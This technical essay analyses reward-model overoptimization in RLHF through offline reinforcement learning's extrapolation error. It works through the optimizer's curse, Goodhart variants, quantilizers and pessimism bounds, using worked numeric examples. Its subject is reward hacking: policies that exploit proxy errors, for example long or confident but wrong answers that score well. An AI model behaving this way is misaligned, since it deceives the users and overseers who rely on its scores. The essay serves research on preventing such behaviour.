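# Offline extrapolation error as a model of optimizing against learned proxies

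## Critics, reward models and errors on unseen actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making rule from a fixed log of past behaviour. The log records what somebody did, what happened next and how well it went, and the learner must find a better rule without trying anything out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of health care, where hospitals hold years of treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. A characteristic fault of offline learning is that training pushes the rule towards actions the log does not cover, because the network that scores actions overrates some of those actions.

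Something very similar seems to happen with language models. Developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. If they adjust it too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to extrapolation error, the term in offline reinforcement learning for a scoring network's mistakes on unfamiliar actions. If this is right, developers of language models can borrow the remedies that offline researchers have already worked out.

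### A robot arm and its log

A robot arm has to lift a mug. At each moment the arm is in some *state*, made up of its joint angles, the position of the gripper and the camera's view of the table. It takes an *action*, say a motor command for the next tenth of a second, and receives a *reward*, here 1 when the mug leaves the table and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. The aim is a policy with a high *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted slightly less by a discount factor γ just below 1. Human operators have driven the arm by joystick for a month, and the dataset records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. Whatever produced the actions in the data is called the *behaviour policy*, which here is the operators.

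*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the arm cannot easily improve on the behaviour policy by copying the operators' actions. To do better, the learner has to compare those actions with ones the operators did not take, which Levine and colleagues describe as asking "what if" questions of the data. It makes this comparison with a *critic*, a network Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

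The log records how the operators' attempts ended. It cannot record how an attempt would have ended under some other policy, so the critic has no direct label to learn from. Its training target is the reward just received plus its own prediction (usually from a slightly older copy of the network) for the next step:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the current policy would choose there. Training a predictor on targets that contain its own predictions is called *bootstrapping*.

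Suppose the gripper is around the mug's handle and γ is 0.99. The operators always closed it gently at this point, and the critic correctly values that action at 0.9. They never closed it at full force, but the critic still outputs a value for that action, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. Suppose that value is 1.4, which is impossible because the task's return cannot exceed 1. The policy takes the action with the highest value, so it switches to full force. The previous action, lowering the gripper onto the handle, appears hundreds of times in the log. Its target should be about 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, but it is now 0.99 × 1.4 = 1.39. The error has spread to a well-recorded action, and the next round of training carries it back another step.

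In this example only the action was unfamiliar. Levine and colleagues stress that this is true in general, because during training the critic is evaluated only on states from the log, and the errors come from the actions the policy chooses for the target. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the arm runs on its own and its actions take it to places the operators never went.

### Extrapolation error and its three causes

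Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, defined *extrapolation error* as assigning unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. They attributed it to a mismatch between the data the policy would generate and the logged data, and named three causes.

The simplest cause of these errors is *absent data*. If the log has nothing near full-force gripping, the estimate for it depends on how the network interpolates and extrapolates from its training points, and can be arbitrarily bad.

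*Model bias* occurs when the logged outcomes of an action don't match their true probabilities. Suppose the mug slips out of a gentle grip one time in ten, but the log contains only three gentle grips in a particular state, all successful. The critic then learns as if the mug never slips in that state. Any environment with random outcomes produces this bias when the sample is finite.

*Training mismatch* can occur even when data is plentiful. Training weights each logged step by how often it occurs, so the critic fits common actions closely and rare ones loosely. A policy that favours a rare action then relies on the critic where it was trained least. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that giving rare steps more weight still fails where the log has no such steps.

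None of the three causes favours overestimates, so a critic should underestimate the value of an unlogged action about as often as it overestimates it. The bias comes from choosing the maximum. Suppose ten unlogged actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. The average error is zero, but the policy picks the highest of the ten estimates. That estimate is 0.7 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Bootstrapping then copies the 0.7 into the targets for earlier steps. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) gives the same account and adds that small datasets make the bias worse because more of the possible actions are missing from the log.

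An agent that can act in the world corrects this error by itself. It tries the full-force grip, the mug breaks, and the estimate comes down. Fujimoto and colleagues say the error can even be useful in that setting, because it leads the agent to explore the actions it overrates. An offline agent cannot try the grip, so its estimate stays too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an asymmetry in which online learning can be unsafe because the agent explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations. Fujimoto and colleagues tested their account on tasks including Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

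### A reward model in place of the critic

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats a language model's prompt as the state and its whole response as the action. Training usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. Developers sample two of its responses to the same prompt, such as two summaries of a long email, and ask a person which is better. Comparing two summaries is much easier for people than writing the ideal one.

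The reward model R(x, y) gives a single number to a response y for a prompt x. In practice it is a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. The comparisons contain no scores, only choices, and the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

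The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every response for a prompt changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

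The reward model is a *proxy*, a learned score that stands in for the true objective, which is what people want from the answer. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. He also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model keeps improving on its training data while it does worse on new data of the same kind. In overoptimization, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective first improves and then declines. *Reward hacking*, a closely related term, refers to responses that score highly on the proxy in ways that do not serve the objective. Asking people about every response is expensive, so most experiments use a large reward model in place of the true objective. Its score is the *gold reward*, and a smaller reward model trained on its choices is the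 proxy. Gao and colleagues introduced this setup to measure how the gold reward changes as optimization proceeds.

There are two common ways to optimize against a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model they started from:

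$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The other way is *best-of-n*, in which the starting model writes n responses and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. No parameters change, but choosing the highest of n scores is the same operation that caused the arm's problem.

### Measuring distance, and what counts as covered

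The penalty in that formula is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). For each response that the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the new policy than under the reference policy, and average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

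The KL divergence between two policies is measured in *nats* when computed with natural logarithms, and it is 0 when the policies are identical. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it directly as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The *chi-squared divergence* uses the same ratio of probabilities and squares it:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

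Levine and colleagues place the KL and chi-squared divergences in one family, the f-divergences, but the two treat rare responses very differently. Suppose that the reference policy writes some response once in 10,000 attempts and the new policy writes it once in 100, with the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.036 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. If the reference policy instead writes that response once in a million attempts, the KL divergence rises only to 0.082 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 100. A policy can therefore put a noticeable share of its answers on responses that the reference policy almost never writes and still have a small KL divergence.

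A policy stays within the *support* of the data if it takes only actions to which the behaviour policy gives non-zero probability, however small. Such a policy can still be far from the behaviour policy in KL divergence. If the operators had pushed the gripper in ten directions at random, equally often, a policy that always chose the best direction would be within their support but at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from them. Levine and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a limit on KL divergence can rule out the improvement one wants.

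The strict definition of support excludes almost nothing for language models. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a language model's output layer gives every possible response a probability above zero, so no response lies outside the model's support. They use this to justify reweighting the labelled pairs so that those the current policy would be likely to write count for more. This is mathematically sound, but a finite dataset will almost certainly lack a response that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts. Fujimoto and colleagues' objection to reweighting then applies again, because no weight can make up for a missing example. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove reflects this problem, since it loosens in proportion to the largest weight. Dai and colleagues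 instead estimate which next tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its text) could occur in the reward model's training data, and treat a response as unsupported if it contains even one token that could not. In practice, then, "support" for a language model means non-negligible probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

### How closely the two settings match

| Offline reinforcement learning | Language model and reward model | How close the match is |
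|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reward model | Both are learned scores; only the critic bootstraps |
| Logged actions | Labelled responses | Close; the labels are comparisons, without a reward for each response |
| Behaviour policy | Reference policy | Exact only if the reference policy wrote the labelled responses |
| Unseen action | Out-of-distribution response | Close in practice; no response has zero probability |

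An *out-of-distribution* response is one unlike those the reward model was trained on. Two of the three causes of extrapolation error, absent data and training mismatch, carry over directly to reward models. Ackermann and colleagues work out the mismatch in detail. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting model, but the policy writes different ones from the first update onwards. Unless the reward model is flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere, the parameters that best fit the old responses are generally not the ones that would best fit the new responses, even with unlimited preference data from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines a "reward-model generalization gap" and gives the example of a reward model that learns to use length as a sign of quality. Such a rule might work well on answers of 100 to 300 words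 but give meaningless scores to one of 3,000. The third cause, model bias, has no obvious counterpart, because in the usual set-up one response is one complete action and there is no next state to predict.

With no next state, there is also no bootstrapped target, which is how the arm's false value of 1.4 spread to familiar actions. Reinforcement learning on language models often does use a critic to make training steadier, but that critic learns from responses the current policy has just written. Dai and colleagues argue that an inflated reward will inflate this critic too. Even so, the error starts in the reward model and does not compound as it does offline. The arm's learner also cannot collect new experience, whereas a language model can keep generating new responses and lacks only enough human judgements of them.

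The most doubtful part of the analogy is the pairing of behaviour policy with reference policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set-up where the pairing holds, in which a fixed set of comparisons comes from a behaviour policy such as the fine-tuned starting model. But preference data often comes from elsewhere. PRISM, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, contains responses from 21 language models. Anyone who fits a reward model to PRISM and then keeps a policy close to its own starting point is not keeping it close to the data.

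Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use three main kinds of remedy. A *support constraint* lets the policy choose only actions that the data covers. *Pessimism* means optimizing a deliberately low estimate wherever the data is thin, and an *uncertainty penalty* does this by subtracting a measure of the estimator's uncertainty. All three assume that the learned score is roughly right where there is data and goes wrong elsewhere. That is often a fair assumption for a critic. But a reward model may also be wrong about ordinary responses, for instance because labellers preferred confident answers to correct ones, and then a policy that never leaves the data will still learn to be confidently wrong. Whether overoptimization in language models is the same failure as offline extrapolation error, with the same remedies, therefore depends on whether answers get worse because they have left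 the region that the labels cover, and whether keeping them inside it prevents the decline.

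## Theory: why optimizing a learned estimate seeks out its errors

Overoptimization can happen even when all the answers are familiar. Random errors in a score are enough to make the chosen answer look better than it is, and a score with no random errors can still rank two good answers in the wrong order. The offline remedies work better against some of these faults than others.

### The highest of many noisy scores

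Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to one prompt, and a reward model gives each a score of X + Z, where X is the answer's true quality and Z is the reward model's error. X and Z are independent and standard normal. The reward model has no systematic bias on these answers, which are all of a kind that appeared in its training data. On average, the highest of the 100 scores is about 3.55, but the answer with that score has a true quality of only about 1.77.

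The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. If the error had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the highest score would average 7.93 and its true quality 0.79.

Optimizing harder still produces better answers. The winner's true quality averages 1.09 for best-of-10, 1.77 for best-of-100 and 2.29 for best-of-1,000. Its score averages twice its quality each time, so the gap between them grows too.

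*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. It describes decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project turns out worse than its estimate on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the highest of the estimates' averages.

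If three projects are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty projects, it averages 2.04. The optimizer's curse weakens when one project is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

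Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a prior belief about how good projects usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, with less reliable estimates pulled further. In the example of the 100 answers, this means halving every score, so the developer expects 1.77 and gets 1.77. The same answer still ranks first, however, so the answers don't improve. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose answer A scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and answer B scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2. Their expected true qualities are 1.6 and 0.5, so the developer should choose A. An uncertainty penalty on a reward model relies on the same reasoning.

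*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates overestimating the winner from *regret*, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. The truly best of the 100 answers has an average quality of 2.51, so the regret is about 0.74, and rescaling the scores will not reduce it.

### The same bias in Q-learning

In Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic, the target for each step contains the highest value that the critic gives to any next action. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far noise inflates that maximum. If n actions are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the maximum is too high on average by

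$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions and ε = 0.1, the excess is about 0.067. It disappears when the best action is better than the next best by more than the noise can offset. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with only a few good moves.

Noise can also put the actions in the wrong order. A discount factor makes the values of neighbouring steps on a long route nearly equal, so even a small excess can make an early step look better than a later one. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should fail on a 60-step route with five actions unless ε is below about 0.0094. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With their best-performing type of critic, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Another type often overestimated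 values by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

An excess that large builds up only through bootstrapping, but it can arise without a fixed log, since this robot gathered its own experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats unfamiliar actions as a second difficulty, which offline learning adds to this one.

### When noise lowers true quality

Noise in a score can make the selected answers worse if the errors are occasionally very large. Suppose the reward model scores every answer perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw that adds 100 points whatever the answer's quality. The true quality of the highest-scoring answer averages 1.52 for best-of-10, 2.27 for best-of-100 and 1.37 for best-of-1,000. It falls at 1,000 because there is a 63% chance that at least one answer triggers the flaw, and such an answer is on average no better than the others.

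*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. It assumes that the error in the score is independent of true quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the surviving answers eventually falls back to that of unselected answers. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and "catastrophic" means that optimization ends up gaining nothing.

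Kwa and colleagues also tested a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, by scoring 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for random strings of tokens also showed no sign of a heavy tail with a second reward model, but were ambiguous with Starling. These results are reassuring about the two models, though a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and 16,000 samples would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in a million answers. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

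Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. Let the true quality have variance a, the error variance b, and the two a covariance c. If they are jointly normal, and the threshold m on the score is high, the average quality of the selected answers is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is m/2, in line with the 100 answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if quality varies more than the error does, quality always rises with m, whatever the covariance. Otherwise it can fall as m rises. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. The negative covariance means that the reward model mostly overrates bad answers.

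In the jointly normal case, though, quality either rises at every level of selection or falls at every level, so it cannot show the rise and then fall that defines overoptimization. That pattern requires either occasional huge errors or a relationship between score and quality that changes as optimization proceeds. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the worst answers have the largest errors, and the average quality of the selected answers falls to its minimum.

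### Scoring answers unlike the labelled ones

Let L be the length of an answer in pages, and let its true quality be 4L − L². Quality rises with length up to two pages and falls beyond that. The developers have labels only for answers of up to one page, spread evenly over that range. For simplicity, each label gives the answer's exact quality. The straight line that best fits the labels is 3L + 1/6.

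This line fits the data very well, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.075, and explains 99% of the variation in quality. It would do equally well on held-out answers up to one page long. But it rises without limit as answers get longer, so a policy that optimizes it will write the longest answers it can.

| Length in pages | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 |
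| 3 | 9.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 15.2 | −5 |

This failure is systematic. A million more labels for answers of up to one page would produce the same line, and averaging several reward models of this type would not help, because they would all make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that, in general, a reward model's average error matters less than its error on the answers that optimization selects. Here the average error on the data is 0.075, but the error at five pages is 20.2.

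A more flexible model would not necessarily solve the problem. With exact labels, a quadratic curve would recover the true relationship, but real labels are noisy. Suppose the developers have 100 labels, each with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The fitted quadratic is then accurate to within about 0.09 on typical answers of up to one page, but its prediction for five pages has a standard error of about 13.5. At five pages, the straight line gives a wrong prediction with little apparent uncertainty, while the curve could predict almost anything. Both problems come from the lack of data on such long answers.

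The straight line overestimated quality only because quality levels off. If quality had been 2L + L², which rises faster and faster, the best line would have predicted 14.8 at five pages when the true value was 35, and the policy would have done better than predicted. But a real reward model extrapolates over very many features at once, such as length, politeness and the use of headings. It will overrate some of these and underrate others, and the policy will move furthest along the ones it overrates. Optimization therefore selects the most favourable errors outside the data as well, where the errors are much larger.

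A policy limited to one page, the longest length in the data, gets a quality of 3, far better than −5. The best possible quality is 4, at two pages, so staying within the data loses one point. Any limit between one and three pages would do better than one page, but the labels don't show where quality starts to fall.

### A proxy with no estimation error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem without any estimation. It uses small decision problems in which the proxy reward differs from the true reward but is known exactly for every action, and a computer can find the best policy for the proxy. Optimizing the proxy often raised the true return at first and then lowered it, and the paper gives a geometric explanation.

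A cleaning robot with three actions shows how this happens. Sweeping is truly worth 3, polishing 2 and waiting 0. The proxy reverses the first two, giving 2 to sweeping, 3 to polishing and 0 to waiting. The robot starts by doing each a third of the time, for a true value of 1.67. Suppose it now changes its habits in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest:

1. At first it waits less, and both the proxy and the true value rise. By the time it has stopped waiting, it is polishing 60% of the time and sweeping 40%, and the true value has reached 2.40.
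2. It can no longer raise the proxy by waiting less, so it replaces sweeping with polishing. It ends up polishing all the time, with a proxy value of 3 and a true value of 2.00.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in any problem with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The set of all possible occupancy measures is a solid with flat faces, and optimization moves through it in a straight line until it meets a face. If the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises along this first stretch. The path then has to turn, and the true return may fall after this turn or after later turns at other faces.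 This risk grows with the angle between the two rewards.

Experiments in randomly generated grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped problems tested how common the effect is. Each experiment drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in different proportions to make a series of proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The exact percentage means little for language models, because their rewards are not drawn at random, but the result shows that the effect does not require an unusual proxy.

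They also derived a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward falls. It needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops as soon as any true reward within that limit might start to fall. In the cleaning robot's case, where the angle is 38 degrees, the rule stops at 2.40, the highest true value on the path. But if the proxy had been right about polishing, the rule would have stopped at 2.60 out of a possible 3. In their experiments it prevented every fall but lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. To set the limit, a developer would need to know how wrong the proxy might be, and a reward model does not come with that information.

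If a proxy is within ε of the true reward for every possible policy, the policy with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. The robot's proxy is wrong by at most 1, so the loss can be at most 2, and it is in fact 1. The text-length example has no such limit, because the developers' line is close to the truth only on the data. This is a good reason to think that unfamiliar answers are the greater danger when a reward model is accurate on familiar ones.

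*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also proves that, for any nonzero amount of information, there is some proxy that lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the status quo.

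### Which Goodhart effects the comparison covers

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It splits the extremal kind into model insufficiency, where the fitted model is too simple or has too little data, and change of regime, where the true relationship itself changes.

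| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Does offline extrapolation error match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Best of 100 noisy scores | Partly |
| Extremal, model insufficiency | The fitted relationship fails away from the data | Labels for up to one page | Yes |
| Extremal, change of regime | Score and goal are related differently in another region | The robot once it stops waiting | Only if that region lacks data |
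| Causal | Acting on the score breaks its link with the goal | Confident tone without correct content | Partly |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the score | Breeding cobras for a bounty | No |

Regressional errors affect both offline critics and reward models, and an uncertainty penalty can reduce them where some scores are noisier than others. But a support constraint would not reduce them when choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers, because all 100 are already within the support of the data.

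Change of regime is the closest of these kinds to the cleaning robot's case, though not an exact fit. The proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.79 across all possible mixtures of sweeping, polishing and waiting, but −1 across the mixtures without waiting. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone who had measured only near the ground would be extrapolating to greater heights, just as an offline critic extrapolates beyond its data. The robot's designers, by contrast, could have recorded every action a thousand times and still have the wrong reward. Offline reinforcement learning has no counterpart to this problem because it normally treats the logged rewards as the true ones.

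A causal effect arises when the optimizer changes the measure directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If experts tend to write confidently and correctly, a reward model may learn to reward confidence, and a policy can then learn to sound confident without having the knowledge. Whether this is extrapolation depends on the labels. If they include no confident but wrong answers, the reward model must extrapolate to such answers, and the comparison with offline learning holds. If labellers saw many such answers and preferred them, the reward model has learned exactly the preference in the labels, and keeping the policy close to the labelled answers will not help.

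Adversarial effects require a second party that responds to incentives. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A logged dataset cannot respond to incentives, so adversarial effects have no equivalent in offline learning.

A developer can often tell these cases apart by having people label a sample of the optimized policy's answers. In the example of text length, a few labels for five-page answers would expose the error, and a reward model refitted to them would give very long answers low scores. Fresh labels would also expose an answer that scored highest of the 100 only by luck, since a second judgement is unlikely to repeat the same random error. But if the people who judge the cleaning robot overrate polishing, new labels will contain the same error as the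 old ones.

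## Theory: what constraints and pessimism can guarantee

Labelling new answers by hand is slow and expensive, so a developer needs to know how far it is safe to optimize between rounds of labelling. Several theorems address this, and most apply to both critics and reward models because they treat both as estimates with errors. Some cover methods that limit how much more often the new policy may produce a response than the data did. Others cover methods that lower the score where there is little data. The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

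### How fast errors grow as a policy moves

Let D be the distribution that produced the labelled responses, and let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. The new policy π writes some responses more often than D does and others less often. The *density ratio* π(y)/D(y) measures this, so a ratio of 10 means that the new policy writes the response ten times as often. Weighting each response by its density ratio turns an average over the data into an average over the new policy:

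$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{\pi}{D}\,e\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{D}\Big)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[e^2\right]} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)}\;\varepsilon$$

The middle inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-square values. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data, so the new policy's average error is at most ε times a factor that grows with the chi-squared divergence.

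The bound assumes only that D gives some probability to everything the new policy writes. This assumption fails in the text-length example because no labeled answer is longer than one page. The density ratio for a five-page answer is therefore infinite, and so is the bound.

In the earlier example, the reference policy writes a response once in 10,000 attempts and the new policy writes it once in 100. If the reference policy wrote the labelled data, the chi-squared divergence is 0.98 and the error can grow by a factor of at most 1.41. If the reference policy instead writes that response once in a million attempts, the limit rises to 10. A reward model that is wrong by 1 on this response and correct on all others nearly reaches the limit of 10. Its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.001, and its average error under the new policy is 0.01.

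Best-of-n has a simple formula for the factor, provided no two responses tie:

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

This is 2.9 for n = 16, 7.1 for n = 100 and 22 for n = 1,000. In the earlier example of 100 noisy scores, ε was 1, so the bound allows the winner's score to be 7.1 too high on average, but it was only 1.77 too high. The bound is loose there because the errors were independent of quality. It also covers reward models whose errors are largest on the responses that optimization favours.

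The same inequality applies to a critic at each step, with state-action pairs in place of responses. The error is then the gap between the critic's value for a step and the correct target for that step. These gaps add up along the trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on all steps sum to 100, so an average gap of 0.01 can shift the predicted return by 1.

### Quantilizers

A cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee that does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, proposed a procedure with such a cap and named it the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a program designed to win money on the stock market, whose objective does not account for the possibility of causing a crash.

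A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the responses of the starting model. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in their original proportions. The density ratio is therefore 1/q for every response it keeps and 0 for the rest. For any harm h(y) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\text{base}}\,h\right] \le \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h]$$

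With q = 0.01, a harm that the starting model causes in one response out of 100,000 will occur in at most one out of 1,000. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is, and the developer does not need to know what the harm is. The harm rate reaches the bound if the proxy ranks every harmful response in the top 1%.

With the rare flaw from the previous section, which added 100 points to one answer in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a flawed answer 10% of the time, and the true quality of its answers averages 2.43. With q = 0.001 it returns only flawed answers, and the average falls to 0. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee because its density ratio never exceeds n. The chance that at least one of n responses is harmful is at most n times the chance for a single response.

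The guarantee depends on how often the starting model does harm. If it does harm in one response out of 50, the bound for q = 0.01 is a probability of 2, which rules nothing out. The cap also limits good responses, so an excellent answer that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts will appear at most once in ten million.

Quantilizing each step separately weakens the guarantee exponentially with the number of steps. With q = 0.1, an agent that does this for ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. A developer would therefore do better to rank a language model's whole responses than to rank its tokens one at a time.

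### Pessimism and the coverage of the best policy

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty b(y) from the learned score of each response. Let R̂ be the learned score and R the true reward, and suppose that the penalty is large enough everywhere, so that R̂(y) is never further than b(y) from R(y). Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of R̂ − b, let π* be the truly best policy, and let J be a policy's true average reward. Then

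$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat R - b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat R - b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R - 2b] \;=\; J(\pi^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]$$

The first step holds because the penalized score never exceeds the true reward. The second holds because π̂ maximizes the penalized score, and the third because R̂ is at most b below R. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most twice the average penalty under the best policy.

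The result does not depend on the penalty for any other policy. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound is the sum of b's averages under the best policy and the chosen policy, and optimization steers the chosen policy towards the responses with the largest errors.

Suppose a log contains 400 trials of one action whose true value is 1, and a single trial of each of 50 other actions whose true value is 0. Each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 single results averages 2.25, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will almost always choose a worthless one. Subtracting 3.5 divided by the square root of the number of trials from each action's average leaves the good action with a score of about 0.83 and the best of the others with about −1.25. With probability at least 97%, this penalty is at least as large as the error in every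 action's average, and the loss is then at most 0.35. If the good action had only one trial, the limit would be 7, which is too large to be useful.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the corresponding theorem for offline reinforcement learning. They describe the unpenalized learner's fault as a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the errors depend on the same data. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task, and at each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts the penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must exceed the error in the one-step estimate for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. The loss is then at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur.

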